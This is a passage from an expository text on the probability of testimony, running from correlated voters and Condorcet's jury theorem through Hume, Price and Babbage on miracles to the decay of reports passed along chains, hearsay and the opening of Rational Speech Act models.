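The formula comes from matching variances. If each source scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and each score has variance σ², then the share of m independent sources that are right has variance σ²/m. A correlation of c between each pair raises the variance for n sources to σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the formula this way and limits its claim to how tightly the vote share concentrates. The formula is exact for that variance, but not for the accuracy of the majority or the likelihood ratio of a set of reports.

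The effective number of independent voters can greatly overstate how often a majority is right. In a standard model, each voter copies an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is π². Suppose everyone's accuracy is 0.6 and π is 0.2. The correlation is only 0.04, so a very large crowd has an effective number of 25, and 25 independent voters would have a correct majority 85 per cent of the time. But when the leader is wrong, each voter is right with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority of a large crowd will be wrong too. The majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 51 voters and 64 per cent with 1,001. With enough voters, this falls to 60 per cent, the same as the leader's own accuracy. At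 this level of accuracy, a very large crowd does better than the leader only if its members copy him less than one time in six.

Here the crowd becomes more accurate at first and then less so. Kaniovski (2008) found the opposite pattern in another model, where enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it. Pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine the majority's accuracy, since, as *More, better or different?* (2024) notes, a full description also requires the correlations within every larger subgroup. Suppose three voters are each right half the time. On three occasions out of four, exactly two of them are right, with each pair equally likely, and on the fourth none is. Any two voters are independent, yet the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. If right and wrong are swapped throughout, the majority is right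 only 25 per cent of the time, though every pair is still uncorrelated.

### Ladha's results

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion can hold even when votes are not independent. If the average correlation between voters is low enough, a majority vote still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance (the correlation before rescaling) becomes small as the group grows.

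To see what the condition requires, suppose a thousand journalists work in newsrooms of ten, and everyone in a newsroom always says the same thing. Two journalists picked at random rarely share a newsroom, so the average correlation is about 0.009 and the effective number is 100, one for each newsroom. The effective number rises as more newsrooms open. But if all the journalists belong to three schools of thought, the effective number stays at three however many journalists there are. Ladha had this second kind of case in mind when he linked the theorem to free speech, because without free speech a few schools can dominate.

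Ladha's 1993 paper considers an observer who can't tell the voters apart, so to her any six voters are as likely to be the correct ones as any other six. If this holds for groups of every size, a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that the votes behave like tosses of a single coin whose bias she doesn't know. The bias is the voters' accuracy on this question, and the correlation comes from her uncertainty about it. Ladha proved that for several shapes of that uncertainty, the majority is at least as accurate as one voter. (The paper says "more accurate", but a majority can't improve on voters who are always right.) A third paper, from 1995, showed that more independence can make majorities more accurate.

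### Evidence that everyone shares

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who made that correction in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, think that these models don't make clear where the correlations come from. They also object that Condorcet's theorem implies more accuracy than any real electorate has. Under the theorem, 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time would reach a wrong verdict only about once in eight billion decisions.

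They attribute the dependence to common causes. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. But the economists all read the same figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. Even weather that gives them all headaches would correlate their errors. Keeping sources apart therefore stops them from copying each other but doesn't make them conditionally independent.

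Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold all the common causes fixed, as well as the truth. Once the figures, the theories and the weather are given, one economist's forecast carries no further information about another's. But this makes Condorcet's other assumption, that each person is right more often than not, harder to defend, because economists who meet it in general may be wrong more often than not when the figures mislead them. Suppose half of all questions are easy and each economist gets 99 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 49 per cent right. One economist is then right in 74 per cent of cases. The majority of a panel of 101 is right in 71 per cent, and that of a panel of 10,001 in 51 per cent, because a very large panel is almost sure to get the hard questions wrong.

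To exclude such cases, they assume that accuracy on a question is at least as likely to exceed a half by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. An accuracy of 0.6, for instance, must be at least as common as one of 0.4. Larger groups are then at least as good as smaller ones, but their chance of being right no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the probability that accuracy on the question is above a half, plus half the probability that it is exactly a half. If accuracy is above a half on 80 per cent of questions and below a half on the rest, no panel of any size can be expected to be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

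Dietrich and List had found a similar limit for courtrooms, where every juror sees the same evidence. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 per cent of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the prior is 0.5, one vote for guilt raises the probability of guilt to 0.74, two to 0.85 and three to 0.89. Twelve raise it to about 0.90, which is the limit, because the votes can show only which way the evidence points, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. A court that required a probability of 0.95 could therefore never convict on the votes alone, however many jurors agreed. A second, independent body of evidence of the same quality would raise the probability to 0.99 if it also pointed to guilt.

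The limit disappears if every source can produce its own new evidence, as when doctors each run a separate test on a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, this probably doesn't often happen in full, since something in the patient's physiology may distort all the tests at once.

### Sources who think about how their votes will count

So far we have assumed that voters say what they believe. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that voters may have a reason to vote against their own belief even when they want only a correct verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a jury of nine that decides by majority. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty reasons that her vote affects the verdict only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think he is innocent, so innocence is more likely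 than she had supposed, and she votes to acquit.

The inference needs an assumption that the example leaves out. If jurors make both kinds of error equally often, the four votes on each side cancel, and she should stick to her own view. But suppose jurors vote "guilty" for 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 40 per cent of innocent ones. A guilty vote then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an innocent vote has one of 1/3. With a prior of 0.5, her own evidence raises the probability of guilt to 0.67. An even split among the others lowers it to 0.28, which makes acquittal the better verdict.

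Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that the problem is worst when a guilty verdict must be unanimous. In the same jury, a juror whose evidence suggests innocence can affect the result only if the other eight have all voted "guilty". If they voted sincerely, the odds of guilt are 2⁸/3, or about 85 to 1, and she should vote against her evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that large juries still approach the truth under rules that require a fixed share of votes short of unanimity.

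One reply is that the juror's reasoning assumes her colleagues vote sincerely. If they all reason as she does, she learns nothing from their votes. Another reply is that a different voting rule can make sincerity rational. With the error rates above, requiring six guilty votes out of nine would make it rational, because a juror whose vote decided the matter would then do best to follow her own evidence. Jurors may also share what they know before they vote, and real people may not calculate in this way.

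Dietrich and Spiekermann add that most voters care at least a little about being sincere. In a large group this is enough to keep them voting sincerely, because a single vote so rarely decides the outcome. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that any one of them will break a tie is about 3 in 100 billion. For someone gathering testimony, the objection matters mainly when the sources know how she will combine their reports. A neighbour who has no idea who else she will ask can't plan his answer around breaking a tie.

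### A procedure for counting dependent reports

1. Draw a circle for the claim and one for each report. Add anything that could have influenced more than one report, such as a document, a method, a rumour or poor light, whether or not it has anything to do with the claim. Draw an arrow between two reports if one source may have copied the other.
2. List the states each common cause could be in, and estimate how probable each state is if the claim is true and if it is false.
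3. Within each state, multiply the probabilities of the reports. For a possible copier, use the probability of his report given the one he may have copied.
4. Average the results over the states, once for the claim being true and once for its being false. The first average divided by the second is the likelihood ratio for the whole set of reports.

Suppose three neighbours from the same block tell the detective that they saw Forbes enter the building. They all saw the man by the light of one street lamp, which works on 70 per cent of nights. When it works, each neighbour has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. When it doesn't, each says "Forbes" with a probability of 0.6 whoever it was. The probability of three such reports is

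0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.575 if it was Forbes

0.7 × 0.1³ + 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.066 if it was not

The likelihood ratio is 8.8, which raises her prior of 0.3 to 0.79. If she had averaged over whether the lamp was working separately for each neighbour and then multiplied the results, she would have got a ratio of 34 and a belief of 0.94. If a fourth neighbour from the block agreed, her belief would rise from 0.79 to 0.85. She would learn more by finding out whether the lamp was working that night, because her belief should rise above 0.99 if it was and return to 0.3 if it was not.

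## Reports of very improbable events

The customer began with a probability of 0.1 that her brake pads were unsafe, and the detective with a probability of 0.3 that Forbes was in the building. The starting probability is much lower for an event that nobody has ever known to happen. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume considers a man who claims to have seen a dead person come back to life. Hume would believe him only if it would be "more miraculous" for the man to be lying or deceived than for the dead person to have revived. Commentators call this rule Hume's maxim. In terms of probability, a listener should believe a report only if its falsehood would be less probable than the event.

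Richard Price replied to Hume in a 1767 dissertation, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price pointed out that people believe reports of improbable events every day. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet everyone accepts the result from an ordinary report. He wrote that it is very common for "the slightest testimony to overcome an almost infinite improbability". Mistaken reports are much more common than wins by any given ticket, so Hume's maxim seems to imply that nobody should believe a lottery result.

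### The probability of this particular false report

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a witness who names the winner correctly 99 times in 100 says that ticket 79 has won. When he is wrong, he is equally likely to name any of the losing tickets. In 100 million draws, ticket 79 wins 100 times, and he names it 99 of those times. He also makes about a million mistakes in the other draws, but they are spread over so many tickets that only one is a false report of 79. Ticket 79 has won in 99 of the 100 draws in which he names it, so the listener should give the report a probability of 0.99.

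Now suppose the same witness says yes or no to whether an event with a prior probability of one in a million has happened. He is still right 99 times in 100, whether it has happened or not. In 100 million such cases, the event happens 100 times, and he says yes in 99 of them. He also wrongly says yes in 1 per cent of the other 99,999,900 cases, or 999,999 times. Only 99 of his 1,000,098 yeses are true, so a listener who hears him say yes should give the event a probability of about 0.0001.

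The two cases have the same prior, hit rate and frequency of mistakes, but they differ in the probability of this particular false report. If ticket 79 has lost, the probability that he names it is about one in a hundred million, because he could have wrongly named so many other tickets. If the event hasn't happened, the probability that he affirms it is one in a hundred, because he has only one way to be wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million in the first case and 99 in the second.

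Price was right about lotteries, but he thought the point was general. He imagined an honest witness who errs one time in ten and reports that someone drew a black ball from a heap of a hundred. Price held that the report gives the event a probability of 0.9 whether the heap contains 33, 10 or 1 black balls. If the witness mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten, the correct probabilities are 0.82, 0.5 and 0.08 respectively.

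He used a stronger example, a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events prove true two times in three. A reader should give its next such report a probability of two thirds, however uncommon the event. But that figure is already a posterior, because it comes from checking reports of uncommon events and so reflects how rare those events are. A record of accuracy on everyday matters can't replace it, and nobody has a checked record of reports of resurrections.

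### What the maxim compares

"The falsehood of the testimony" could refer to several probabilities. Earman finds two candidates in Price's paraphrase of the maxim and a third in 1991 work by Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel. Each has to be smaller than the prior, which is 0.000001 in both examples.

| Probability that must be smaller than the prior | Ticket 79 | Yes-or-no event |
|---|---|---|
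| that the event did not happen, given the report | 0.01: reject | 0.9999: reject |
| that the witness makes the report, given that the event did not happen | 0.00000001: accept | 0.01: reject |
| that the event does not happen and the witness reports it | 0.00000001: accept | 0.01: reject |

Price's objection succeeds against the version in the top row, which implies that everyone should reject lottery results. The other two versions give the right answers here but can fail when a witness often doesn't report real events. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.01, the witness reports it only one time in ten when it happens, and the probability of a false report is 0.005. The event is twice as probable as a false report. But the probability that the event happens and the witness reports it is only 0.001, so after hearing the report, the listener should give the event a probability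 of one in six.

It always works to compare the probability that the event happened and the witness reported it with the probability that the event did not happen and the witness still reported it. Sobel proposed this in 1996, and Earman's version is equivalent. Earman objects that this makes the maxim a tautology, because it then requires only that the report make the event more likely than not. George Campbell made much the same objection in 1762. They are right about the logic, but the comparison at least requires a listener to estimate how probable this particular false report was, a step that is easy to skip in Price's examples.

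Hume adds that even when the testimony is stronger than the evidence against the event, the listener must subtract the force of that evidence. Earman objects that this counts the prior twice, because the posterior already reflects it.

### Motives and combinations

Condorcet published a paper on the probability of extraordinary facts in 1783, and in 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out two cases in which a witness is wrong one time in ten. If the witness says which of a thousand tickets was drawn, the probability that he is right is 0.9. If he says that someone drew the only white ball from an urn that also holds 999 black ones, the probability that he is right is less than 0.01.

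Laplace then supposed that the witness has a stake in ticket 79 and so names it in one of every nine lies. Belief in his report drops from 0.9 to 0.075. In the lottery with a million tickets, if half of the witness's errors name ticket 79 because he owns it, belief drops from 0.99 to 0.0002. The red jacket in the line-up weakened an identification in the same way.

Laplace used the same reasoning against a form of Pascal's wager in which witnesses promise an infinity of happy lives to those who obey, so that even a tiny chance that they are right seems worth taking. He compared these witnesses to a man who announces that the highest number in an urn has been drawn and has an interest in saying so. Suppose every number is equally likely to be drawn, the man lies one time in ten, and half of his lies name the highest number. The probability that he is right then falls almost in proportion as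 the highest number rises. If that number stands for the happy lives he promises, multiplying it by the probability that he is right always gives less than 18, however many lives he promises.

Two ordinary reports can also add up to an extraordinary one, as when one witness says he saw a man dead a fortnight ago and another says he saw him alive yesterday. Laplace modelled this with two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, puts it in the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness says the first ball was white, another says the second was white, and each is right nine times in ten. Both can be right only if the second draw picked the one white ball from among a million black ones. Given their reports, the probability of this is about 4.5 in a million. The probability that each witness is right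 falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, because one of them is almost certainly wrong and nothing indicates which.

### What the report does to the witness

As with the detective's neighbour, an affirmative report raises trust in a witness only if the claim's prior probability exceeds the randomisation parameter. In the lottery, a witness who guesses uniformly at random has a one-in-a-million chance of naming ticket 79. This equals the prior probability that ticket 79 won, so the report doesn't change our trust in him. Lydia McGrew's *Low prior probability and witness reliability* makes the general point that a witness loses no credibility by reporting an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific.

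The witness to the yes-or-no event does lose credibility. His hit rate of 0.99 and false alarm rate of 0.01 correspond to a reliability of 0.98 and a randomisation parameter of 0.5. If independent witnesses of the same quality agree with him, the figures change as follows:

| Witnesses who affirm the event | Belief in the event | Trust in each witness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
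| 2 | 0.0097 | 0.0096 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first report almost destroys the witness's credibility, but it also makes the event 99 times as probable as before. McGrew notes both effects, and also that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility that one of them lost. In this example, it takes four witnesses to restore trust to its original level.

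Robert Fogelin, one of Hume's defenders, used the example of a man called Henry to argue that low priors alone can make testimony unbelievable. Henry tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, until his friends stop believing him. McGrew replies in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (2012) that Henry loses credibility because he tells several stories about events that would have been independent of each other. She compares him to someone who claims to have won several lotteries.

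Suppose 99 people in 100 are honest, an honest person meets a celebrity one week in a thousand, and a fantasist invents a meeting one week in fifty. After one story, the probability that Henry is honest is 0.83. If he reports another meeting the next week, it falls to 0.20, and after a third it is 0.01. But if he has just started work at a hotel where film stars stay, the first meeting makes the others much less surprising, and his friends have less reason to doubt him.

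### How many witnesses it takes

The anonymous 1699 paper on the credibility of testimony calculated the combined assurance of several witnesses without using the prior probability of the event. If each of N witnesses gives an assurance of a, together they give 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. Six witnesses at 0.99 would then leave a doubt of one in a trillion, however improbable the event.

The mathematician Charles Babbage reintroduced the prior in 1838, when he set out to refute Hume on Hume's own terms. If m people have died and none has revived, he put the probability that the next will revive at 1/(m + 2), and he set m to a trillion in his example. He assumed that each witness tells ten truths for every falsehood, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. Thirteen such witnesses are enough to make a resurrection more probable than not. Babbage also considered a stricter test, shown in the top row of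 the table of readings, which requires the posterior probability that the reports are false to be smaller than the prior probability of the event. Twenty-five witnesses are enough to meet that requirement.

If the witnesses are more reliable, fewer reports are enough to make the event probable. With prior odds of 1 to a trillion and a likelihood ratio of 99 for each report, the probability of the event is still only about 1 per cent after five reports. The sixth report brings the odds to 0.94 to 1, or roughly even, and the seventh brings them to 93 to 1 in favour.

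The witnesses don't even have to be right more often than wrong. Laplace seems to have assumed that someone who affirms a true event with probability p affirms a false one with probability 1 − p, so that witnesses help only if p is above a half. Earman shows that they need only be more likely to affirm an event if it happened than if it didn't. People who would affirm a real miracle 60 per cent of the time and a false one 55 per cent of the time are poor witnesses, but if 318 of them independently affirmed a miracle, their testimony would overcome odds of a trillion to one against it.

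### A shared motive or delusion

Babbage warned, at the end of the note that The Victorian Web reproduces, that his argument applies only to independent witnesses. Even a very small chance of a common cause of false reports is enough to undo it. Suppose that if the event did not happen, there is one chance in a million that a trick, a shared hope or a plan to deceive would lead all the witnesses to affirm it. The probability of seven false reports then rises from one in a hundred trillion, the figure for independent witnesses, to slightly over one in a million, so the likelihood ratio for all seven reports is below a million. The odds, which were 93 to 1 in favour, become about a million to 1 against, and another thousand witnesses would hardly change them.

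A large crowd's report can make the event at least as likely as not only if the probability of a shared error is no greater than about one in a trillion, the prior probability of the event. This is Hume's maxim applied to the whole crowd instead of to one witness.

Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that would trouble Hume. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog that summarises his argument, adds that probably no real case meets the formal requirement. Witnesses who have not colluded can still all be fooled by the same trick, as when a conjuror appears to saw a woman in half. Earman thinks someone could in principle make witnesses independent by keeping them apart from each other and from the same media stories. But he admits that one would also have to rule out, or allow for, the possibility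 that humans are "hard wired" to have the same strange experiences.

### Earman's charge and Hume's defenders

Hume claimed that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle. Earman takes this to mean that the prior is zero, in which case no likelihood ratio can raise it. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost reasoned justly. But with a prior of zero, Earman argues, the prince could never have learned about ice from anyone's testimony, and scientists could never accept a report that contradicted an established law. Price had already explained why the prior should stay above zero. If a die of unknown construction has shown the same face a million times, most of its sides probably carry that face, but that is no reason to think that all of them do.

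Fogelin, in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003), thinks that critics such as Earman have misread Hume's essay on miracles. On his reading, Hume first argues only that testimony to a miracle must meet extremely high standards, and then that no testimony to a religious miracle has come close to meeting them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews largely agrees, and notes that the second part of the essay, on the poor quality of the actual testimony, would be pointless if the first part had already ruled miracles out.

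Both sides can find support in Hume's text. He would have believed in eight days of darkness over the whole earth in 1600 if authors in every language and travellers from every country agreed about it. But he would not have believed that Queen Elizabeth had died and returned a month later, even if her doctors, her court and Parliament all said so. In early editions he wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability". In 1768, the year after Price's dissertation appeared, he changed "can ever possibly amount" to "has ever amounted". Fogelin's reading fits the later wording much better than the earlier one.

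William Vanderburgh offered another defence of Hume in 2005, quoted in Debunking Christianity's *In Defense of David Hume* (2018). He argued that the evidence for laws of nature is the best there is, so the evidence for a miracle can at most equal it, and if it does, a listener should suspend judgement. In the calculation with seven witnesses, however, nothing prevents testimony from raising the odds above even. To defend that limit, one would have to show that a shared error is always at least as probable as a miracle, which doesn't follow from the strength of the evidence for the law.

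In practice Earman believes hardly any more miracle stories than Hume did. He would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them. He compares such reports, and those of religious miracles, to faith-healing meetings, where collective excitement makes people incapable of accurate reporting. But he offers this as a personal opinion, which only research into collective hysteria and particular cases could confirm. He seems right that a general argument can't replace that research, because the probability of a shared error differs so much from one crowd to another. He also says that pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. Their existence couldn't be explained by films and television, which can lead thousands of people to tell the same story.

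## Reports passed from person to person

Anyone who reads about a miracle today relies on both the first witnesses and the people who repeated or copied their story. In 1699, two writers tried to calculate how much credibility testimony loses as it passes from person to person.

### Subtracting and multiplying

One was John Craig, whose treatise has appeared in French as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (Craig, 2011). He assumed that all witnesses are equally credible and that each person who passes a story on adds the same amount of doubt. Time adds further doubt, in proportion to its square. (So does distance, if the story is about something that still exists.) He then chose figures. If one original witness contributes 1 unit of probability, each later teller removes a tenth of a unit, and the first 50 years, the length of a teller's life, remove a hundredth. The four evangelists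 contribute 4 units, so a purely oral tradition about Christ runs out after n lifetimes, when

4 − (n − 1)/10 − n²/100 = 0

This makes n nearly 16, or about 800 years. Craig assumed that a written account was worth ten spoken ones and that a copy lasted 200 years, which gave the written history 3,150 years. He concluded that Christ must return before then.

The statistician Stephen Stigler, quoted in the University of St Andrews' *John Craig*, reads Craig's "probability" as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. That would justify adding the contributions of independent witnesses, but not subtracting a fixed amount for each person who retells the story. With enough retellings, Craig's total falls below zero, and a negative logarithm would mean that the story is evidence against the event it reports.

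The other writer was George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells, who wrote the anonymous paper on testimony that left out the prior, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. Edmund Gibson, the clergyman who sent it to the *Philosophical Transactions*, worried in *Letter 0601* that a recent article there had helped deists and atheists. Hooper multiplied, whereas Craig had subtracted. He compared a report that passes through several hands to money due in several years' time. If each teller passes on 100/106 of the certainty he received, the loss is the same as discounting at 6 per cent a year, and half the certainty is gone after 12 tellers. Hooper thought the story was then an even bet. For written copies he suggested 100/101, so that certainty falls to a half after 70 copies, or 7,000 years if each copy lasts a century.

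### A claim that can flip at each link

The simplest modern model supports Hooper's multiplication but not his even bet. Suppose a claim has only two versions, yes and no, and each person in the chain switches it with probability e, whichever version he received. Let pₙ be the probability that the version after n links is right. The next version is right if this one is right and the next teller keeps it, or if this one is wrong and the next teller switches it.

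pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ)e

Subtracting a half from both sides gives

pₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₙ − ½)

Each link therefore multiplies the distance from a half by 1 − 2e. The chain starts from the truth, where that distance is a half, so

pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

The table uses an error rate of 5 per cent and counts the eyewitness as the first link.

| Links | Probability that the version is right | Likelihood ratio |
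|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.503 | 1.01 |

The detective's prior for Forbes was 0.3. If she hears at tenth hand that he was in the building, her belief should rise only to 0.47. Five conditionally independent chains of that length have a combined likelihood ratio of about 38, which would raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.94.

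The reliability of a chain, its hit rate minus its false alarm rate, is (1 − 2e)ⁿ, the product of the reliabilities of its links. This is Hooper's rule. The probability that the story is true also depends on the prior. A chain with a reliability of a half has a likelihood ratio of 3, like the detective's first neighbour, so its report raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.75 and a prior of one in a thousand to about three in a thousand. As a chain grows longer, belief returns to the prior, not to zero.

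### What later tellers can't put back

The tenth teller knows about the event only through the version she heard from the ninth. The likelihood ratio of her report is therefore a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of the versions she might have heard, where each version's weight is the probability that she would have heard it and then given that report if the claim were false. An average can't lie outside the range of its values, so her report can't be stronger evidence than the strongest version that could have reached her. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. An editor can make a tenth-hand rumour clearer and more confident, but its likelihood ratio will still be about 2. If he checks the rumour against the building's door records, he adds a new source, and the limit no longer applies.

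The other remedy is to shorten the chain. If the tenth teller can name the eyewitness, the detective can ask him directly and get a likelihood ratio of 19 instead of 2. She can also use names to check whether several chains have the same origin. If all five chains began with one eyewitness and separated after him, their combined ratio is about 14 instead of 38, and adding more chains from him could not raise it above 19.

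Copyists make fewer mistakes than people who repeat a claim from memory. If each copyist changes the claim one time in 200, a chain of ten still gives a likelihood ratio of about 20, slightly better than one oral teller. Earlier copies may also survive, and if the first does, a reader of the tenth can consult it and avoid any errors made by the nine later copyists.

### Drift towards what the tellers expect

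The discussion so far has treated errors as equally likely in both directions, but people tend to change a story into something more familiar. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in experiments published in 1932, in which each person reproduced the previous person's version from memory. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes two of them. In one, English speakers retold a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and its supernatural details disappeared or gave way to things familiar in English culture. In the other, people redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl, and it became a cat.

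Bartlett had little control over such rich material, so Xu and Griffiths worked out what should happen with something simpler, the width of a fish. A person who remembers a width imperfectly should combine the memory with what she knows about fish. If both follow a normal distribution, her best estimate is

λ × remembered width + (1 − λ) × expected width

where λ is 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance). Suppose people expect fish to be about 30 millimetres wide, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Then λ is 0.8. A fish of 50 millimetres becomes 46 on average after one reproduction, 37 after five and 32 after ten. Each person's adjustment makes her own estimate more accurate on average, yet together the adjustments erase what was unusual about this fish.

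Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish had proved a more general result. If the tellers share a prior and each draws her reconstruction from her posterior, the versions far along a chain have nearly the same distribution as versions made up from the tellers' expectations alone. Retelling leaves that distribution unchanged, and a chain that starts elsewhere moves towards it as the influence of the starting point fades. This convergence is faster when memories are noisier and slower when expectations are vaguer. Xu and Griffiths report that four experiments confirmed their predictions, both when a reproduction passed between people and when the same person received her own earlier answers. The theorem assumes that everyone is trying to be accurate, so other motives could add further distortions.

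The same drift makes a yes-or-no rumour better evidence when it goes against what the tellers expected than when it suits them. Suppose people find it easy to believe that Forbes was in the building, so that each teller turns a no into a yes 10 per cent of the time and a yes into a no only 2 per cent of the time. After ten links, the rumour says yes with a probability of 0.88 if he was there and 0.60 if he was not. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that he was there by only 1.5, while a no multiplies the odds that he was elsewhere by 3.3. The chain has a reliability of 0.28 and a randomisation parameter of 0.83, which is how often tellers like these would end up saying yes whatever had happened.

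### How a warning changes

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested this kind of drift with information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of it, then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on for up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the next conversation and 3 reached the last, all distorted. The tellers also introduced 7 new pieces, 2 of which survived to the end.

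Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth person made about 11 per cent as many reassuring statements as the first, and about 24 per cent as many alarming ones. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to leave out more of the reassuring statements, but the correlation was only 0.25. They gave their ratings after the conversations, so what some of them said may also have shaped their opinions. Listeners' views moved towards the slant of the message they heard, and moved more when that slant was further from their earlier view.

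In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether showing people the original articles reduces the bias that builds up as messages are passed on. They had 154 people in 14 chains write messages about either nuclear energy or food additives. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth person. On one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. On the other, the sixth person also saw the balanced articles that the first person had read. Those who saw the articles distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent on the other branch, and added more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those on the other branch. Jagiello and Hills conclude that the articles failed to reduce the bias, but with only seven chains on each topic, they could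 easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Researchers have also built chains out of language models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains, each of which retold a 195-word news story about library repairs 100 times. Of 26 details, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, while half of the hedges were gone after one retelling. Hooper's assumption that an error is equally likely to fall on any part of a narrative was clearly false here. At the end of the chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the story for a human reader, which barely changed the average number of details, from 8.7 to 8.8.

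Other chains started from ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so a reader at the end of a chain could learn almost nothing from the tone about how sure the original writer had been. These results all came from one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was told to share "the important parts" and so had a reason to leave things out. But *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also reports distortion in chains of repeated translation, where nobody asks for a summary, and adding languages or models often made it worse.

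### Hearsay as a series of inferences

Suppose a neighbour tells a court, "The baker told me she saw Forbes go in." A hearsay rule restricts the use of such second-hand statements to prove that what the absent person said is true. The neighbour may be a good witness to the fact that the baker said it. To get from there to Forbes, the court also has to rely on the baker, who could have failed in four ways:

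- perception: she mistook another man for Forbes
- memory: she saw Forbes, but on a different night
- sincerity: she didn't believe what she said
- wording: she said something that the neighbour understood differently

The neighbour could have failed in the same four ways when he heard and repeated her remark. Hooper included the first three in his paper, where he rated reporters by their integrity and their ability to take in and remember information.

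If each of these steps has a reliability of 0.95, and a failure at any step makes the report equally likely to be right or wrong, one person's report has a reliability of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, and a likelihood ratio of 9.8. A report passed through two people has eight steps, and its ratio falls to 4.9. The court can question only the neighbour. If questioning raises the reliability of each of his steps to 0.99, the ratio for the whole chain rises to about 8. If the baker came to court and questioning raised the reliability of her steps by the same amount, her own report would have a ratio of about 50.

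On these figures, second-hand testimony is still evidence, and a court that excludes it loses some information. Exclusion makes more sense if jurors would otherwise treat the neighbour's story as if they had heard it from the baker, or if it gives the lawyers a reason to bring the baker to court. The coin-toss assumption also gives too much weight to the word of a baker with a grudge against Forbes, because nearly all her lies would go against Forbes, just as Laplace's witness with a stake in ticket 79 would nearly always lie about that ticket.

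Questioning the neighbour may do little to reveal that he misunderstood the baker's words. If she said, "It looked like Forbes," and he took her to mean that it was Forbes, he can repeat his version honestly and with complete confidence.

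## Working out what a speaker means and how much the speaker knows

The baker who said, "It looked like Forbes," could have said, "It was Forbes." A listener who asks why she chose the weaker sentence will conclude that she wasn't sure.

In the textbook example of this kind of inference, a mother says that Alex ate some of the cookies. Listeners tend to conclude that he left a few, although "some" is literally true even if he ate them all. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) sets out the reasoning in Grice's style. The mother could have said "all", which would have been more informative, and she would have said it if she had known it was true. She knows how many cookies Alex ate, so he didn't eat them all.

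On this classic account, the implicature either arises or doesn't. An RSA model gives it a probability, which depends on what else the speaker could have said, how much she knows and what the listener expected.

### The three layers

Let s be a state of the world, such as "Alex ate them all", and let u be an utterance. P(s) is the prior probability of the state. T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is literally true in that state and 0 if it isn't. The model then has three layers:

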